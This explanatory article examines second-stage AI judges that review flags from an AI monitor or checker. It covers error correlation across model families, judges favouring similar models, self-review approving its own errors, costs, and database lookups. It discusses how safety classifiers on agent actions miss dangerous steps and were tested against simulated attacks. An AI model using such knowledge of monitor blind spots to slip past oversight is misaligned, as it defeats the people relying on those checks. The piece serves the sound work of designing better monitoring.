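These rates also change over time. On the same test, Opus 4.7 had a false-alarm rate of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Because the limit is proportional to the accuser's false-alarm rate, a change of that size would more than double the limit. Developers need to measure their own accuser's rates, and measure them again when the provider updates the model.

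The rule can also help decide whether to have a judge at all. If 2% of actions are dangerous, Anthropic's published error rates imply that the second stage of its classifier avoids 794 false alarms per 10,000 actions but adds 21 misses. The second stage is then worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, that limit rises to nearly 780. Both limits are rough because Anthropic measured the misses on so few dangerous actions.

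### How often models make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the overlapping judge upholds half of the false flags. To compare this with real models, suppose that the accuser and the judge each wrongly flag 10% of innocent actions and miss 10% of bad ones when working alone. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The judge then upholds 0.1 + 0.9r of the accuser's false flags and 0.9 + 0.1r of its true ones.

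| Error correlation | False flags upheld | False alarms | Misses in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 98 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 274 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 46% | 451 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 627 | 27 |

There are 49 innocent actions for every bad one, so reducing the correlation always avoids 49 false alarms for each miss it adds. The correlation therefore determines how much a separate judge can help, but it doesn't change this ratio.

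The overlapping judge in the example corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44, which is about as high as the correlation between leading models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

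Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. Judges that are right more than 90% of the time will often agree with one another when the key is wrong, which makes them look more alike than they are. But other studies have also found large overlaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

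Using a judge from a different model family may still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 AI judge set-ups for labelling products in online shops, found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With the assumptions above, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.34 would avoid about 168 false alarms and add about three misses. This is useful, but less than half the gain from the fully independent judge.

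A different model isn't always necessary, however. Anthropic's second stage is the same model as the first, yet it upheld 89% of the true flags and only about 5% of the false ones, close to the independent judge's rates in the example. Many of the first stage's false flags are probably hasty mistakes that the model avoids when it thinks longer. By contrast, the models that reviewed their own reports of software bugs upheld roughly six in ten of their false accusations. Those reports came from a longer search, and the models were more likely to accept them on a second reading.

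### Judges that resemble the accused

A judge that shares the accuser's mistakes produces false alarms, while one that shares the mistakes of the model under review is more likely to miss errors, because it accepts the same wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges by having them mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Shared errors could explain this without favouritism, since a judge that would give the same wrong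 answer will mark it correct whichever model wrote it.

The problem is most severe when a model judges its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of misjudging an answer were 56 times as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so the models mostly failed by approving their own errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 37 models, checking solutions helped most when the checker came from another model family and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems also tended to accept wrong solutions from their own family more often. These findings give more reason to use a checker from another family than the result from Hossain and colleagues does, but Lu and colleagues tested open-weight models of very different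 sizes, which probably differ from one another more than the leading models do.

The strongest evidence for using several models comes from tasks where a wrong answer can take many forms. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models solved olympiad maths problems separately, and the answer most of them agreed on decided which of one model's 12 solutions to select. This gave the right answer 72.6% of the time. Taking the most common of the 12 answers was right 65.4% of the time, and letting the model score its own solutions 62.2%. Independent models rarely make the same mistake in a maths problem, so their wrong answers scatter. Liu expresses the remaining risk as a formula:

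share of cases where all M models agree on a wrong answer = (chance that all M are wrong) × s^M

Here, s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. On one set of maths problems, all the models agreed on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% on a multiple-choice test. A judge that only upholds or clears a flag has one way to be wrong, so s is 1 and wrong rulings always agree. The staged sequence described earlier could recover some of the benefit of wrong answers that differ, because the judge writes down its own findings first, and two models that name different faults in the same log are less convincing than two that name the same one.

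### Different mistakes can still be bad ones

A separate model may avoid the accuser's mistakes but make others because it has less information. In *HALLMARK*, most models wrongly flagged a far larger share of papers published after their training data ended than of earlier papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. A judge with older training data than the accuser could therefore uphold false flags on anything missing from its training data.

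Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found the same kind of mistake when models from other companies reviewed work by Claude Opus 4.6. In 136 of their 1,995 apparent false alarms, the reviewing models claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. That count is approximate because it came from a keyword search and nobody checked it by hand.

Lack of context can also cause misses, as it does for the uninformed judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it on simulated attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version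 had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

That is a large gain from a change that required no second model. In the worked example, giving the uninformed judge enough context to match the independent one would prevent 36 misses without adding any false alarms. Developers should therefore check what a separate judge can see before concluding that separation doesn't work.

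### The price of a second model

A separate judge only has to read the flagged items, so it need not double the bill. If reading one flagged item with a separate model costs K more than having the accuser's model reread it, the independent judge pays when

392F > 9M + 1,160K

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, K must be less than about 18% of F. The *SynthAVE* correlations imply a smaller improvement, which lowers this limit to about 9% of F.

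Short items easily meet this condition. If a person earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each false alarm, F is $5 and K can be as high as 91 cents. Reading a citation with Opus 4.7 costs half a cent. But an agent's log can be a thousand times as long as a citation, and reading it could cost several dollars. Using the same model for both stages helps here, because Anthropic's second stage can reuse almost all of the computation from the first, while a model from another company has to process the whole log again.

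The same money might also buy a better accuser. Suppose a stronger model still flags 90% of bad actions but makes half as many false flags, and then judges its own flags as the overlapping judge does. It would produce 245 false alarms and 29 misses. The original accuser with an independent judge would produce 147 fewer false alarms but nine more misses, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm; if a miss is 20 times as bad, the stronger single model is better.

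Experiments with panels of judges also show that extra models can add little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. He estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. On one set of questions, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. But Kohli identified the best judge using the correct answers, which a developer may not have. In the *SynthAVE* tests, the panel did better than every single judge, although its 21 set-ups were worth only about 2.6 votes.

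A small model with different weaknesses is not a good substitute for an accurate judge. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, but the smaller models were wrong about 34% of the time. If a judge had that error rate on both bad and innocent actions, it would uphold about 44% of the accuser's false flags in the worked example, and there would be 79 misses in all. Its limit would be about 1.2, so it would be worth using only if a miss were hardly worse than a false alarm.

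In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6, which had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer for this task rather than from combining two different ones. Combining reviewers' findings, unlike having one reviewer judge the other's flags, reduces misses but keeps the false alarms of both.

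The best second reviewer is sometimes a conventional program rather than another language model. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger combined GPT-5.1 with a program that looks up citations in databases. When GPT-5.1 could decide whether to use the program, the false-alarm rate was 47%. When it always received the program's findings before ruling, the rate was 14%. When the program ruled first and passed only uncertain entries to GPT-5.1, the rate fell to 3.9%, and the combination still caught 97% of the false entries.

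The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this as an upper limit. Still, a database lookup gives the pipeline information that the models lack, whereas another model may only repeat what the accuser already believed. Similarly, a program could check who owns a branch before any model judges whether a coding agent should have deleted it.
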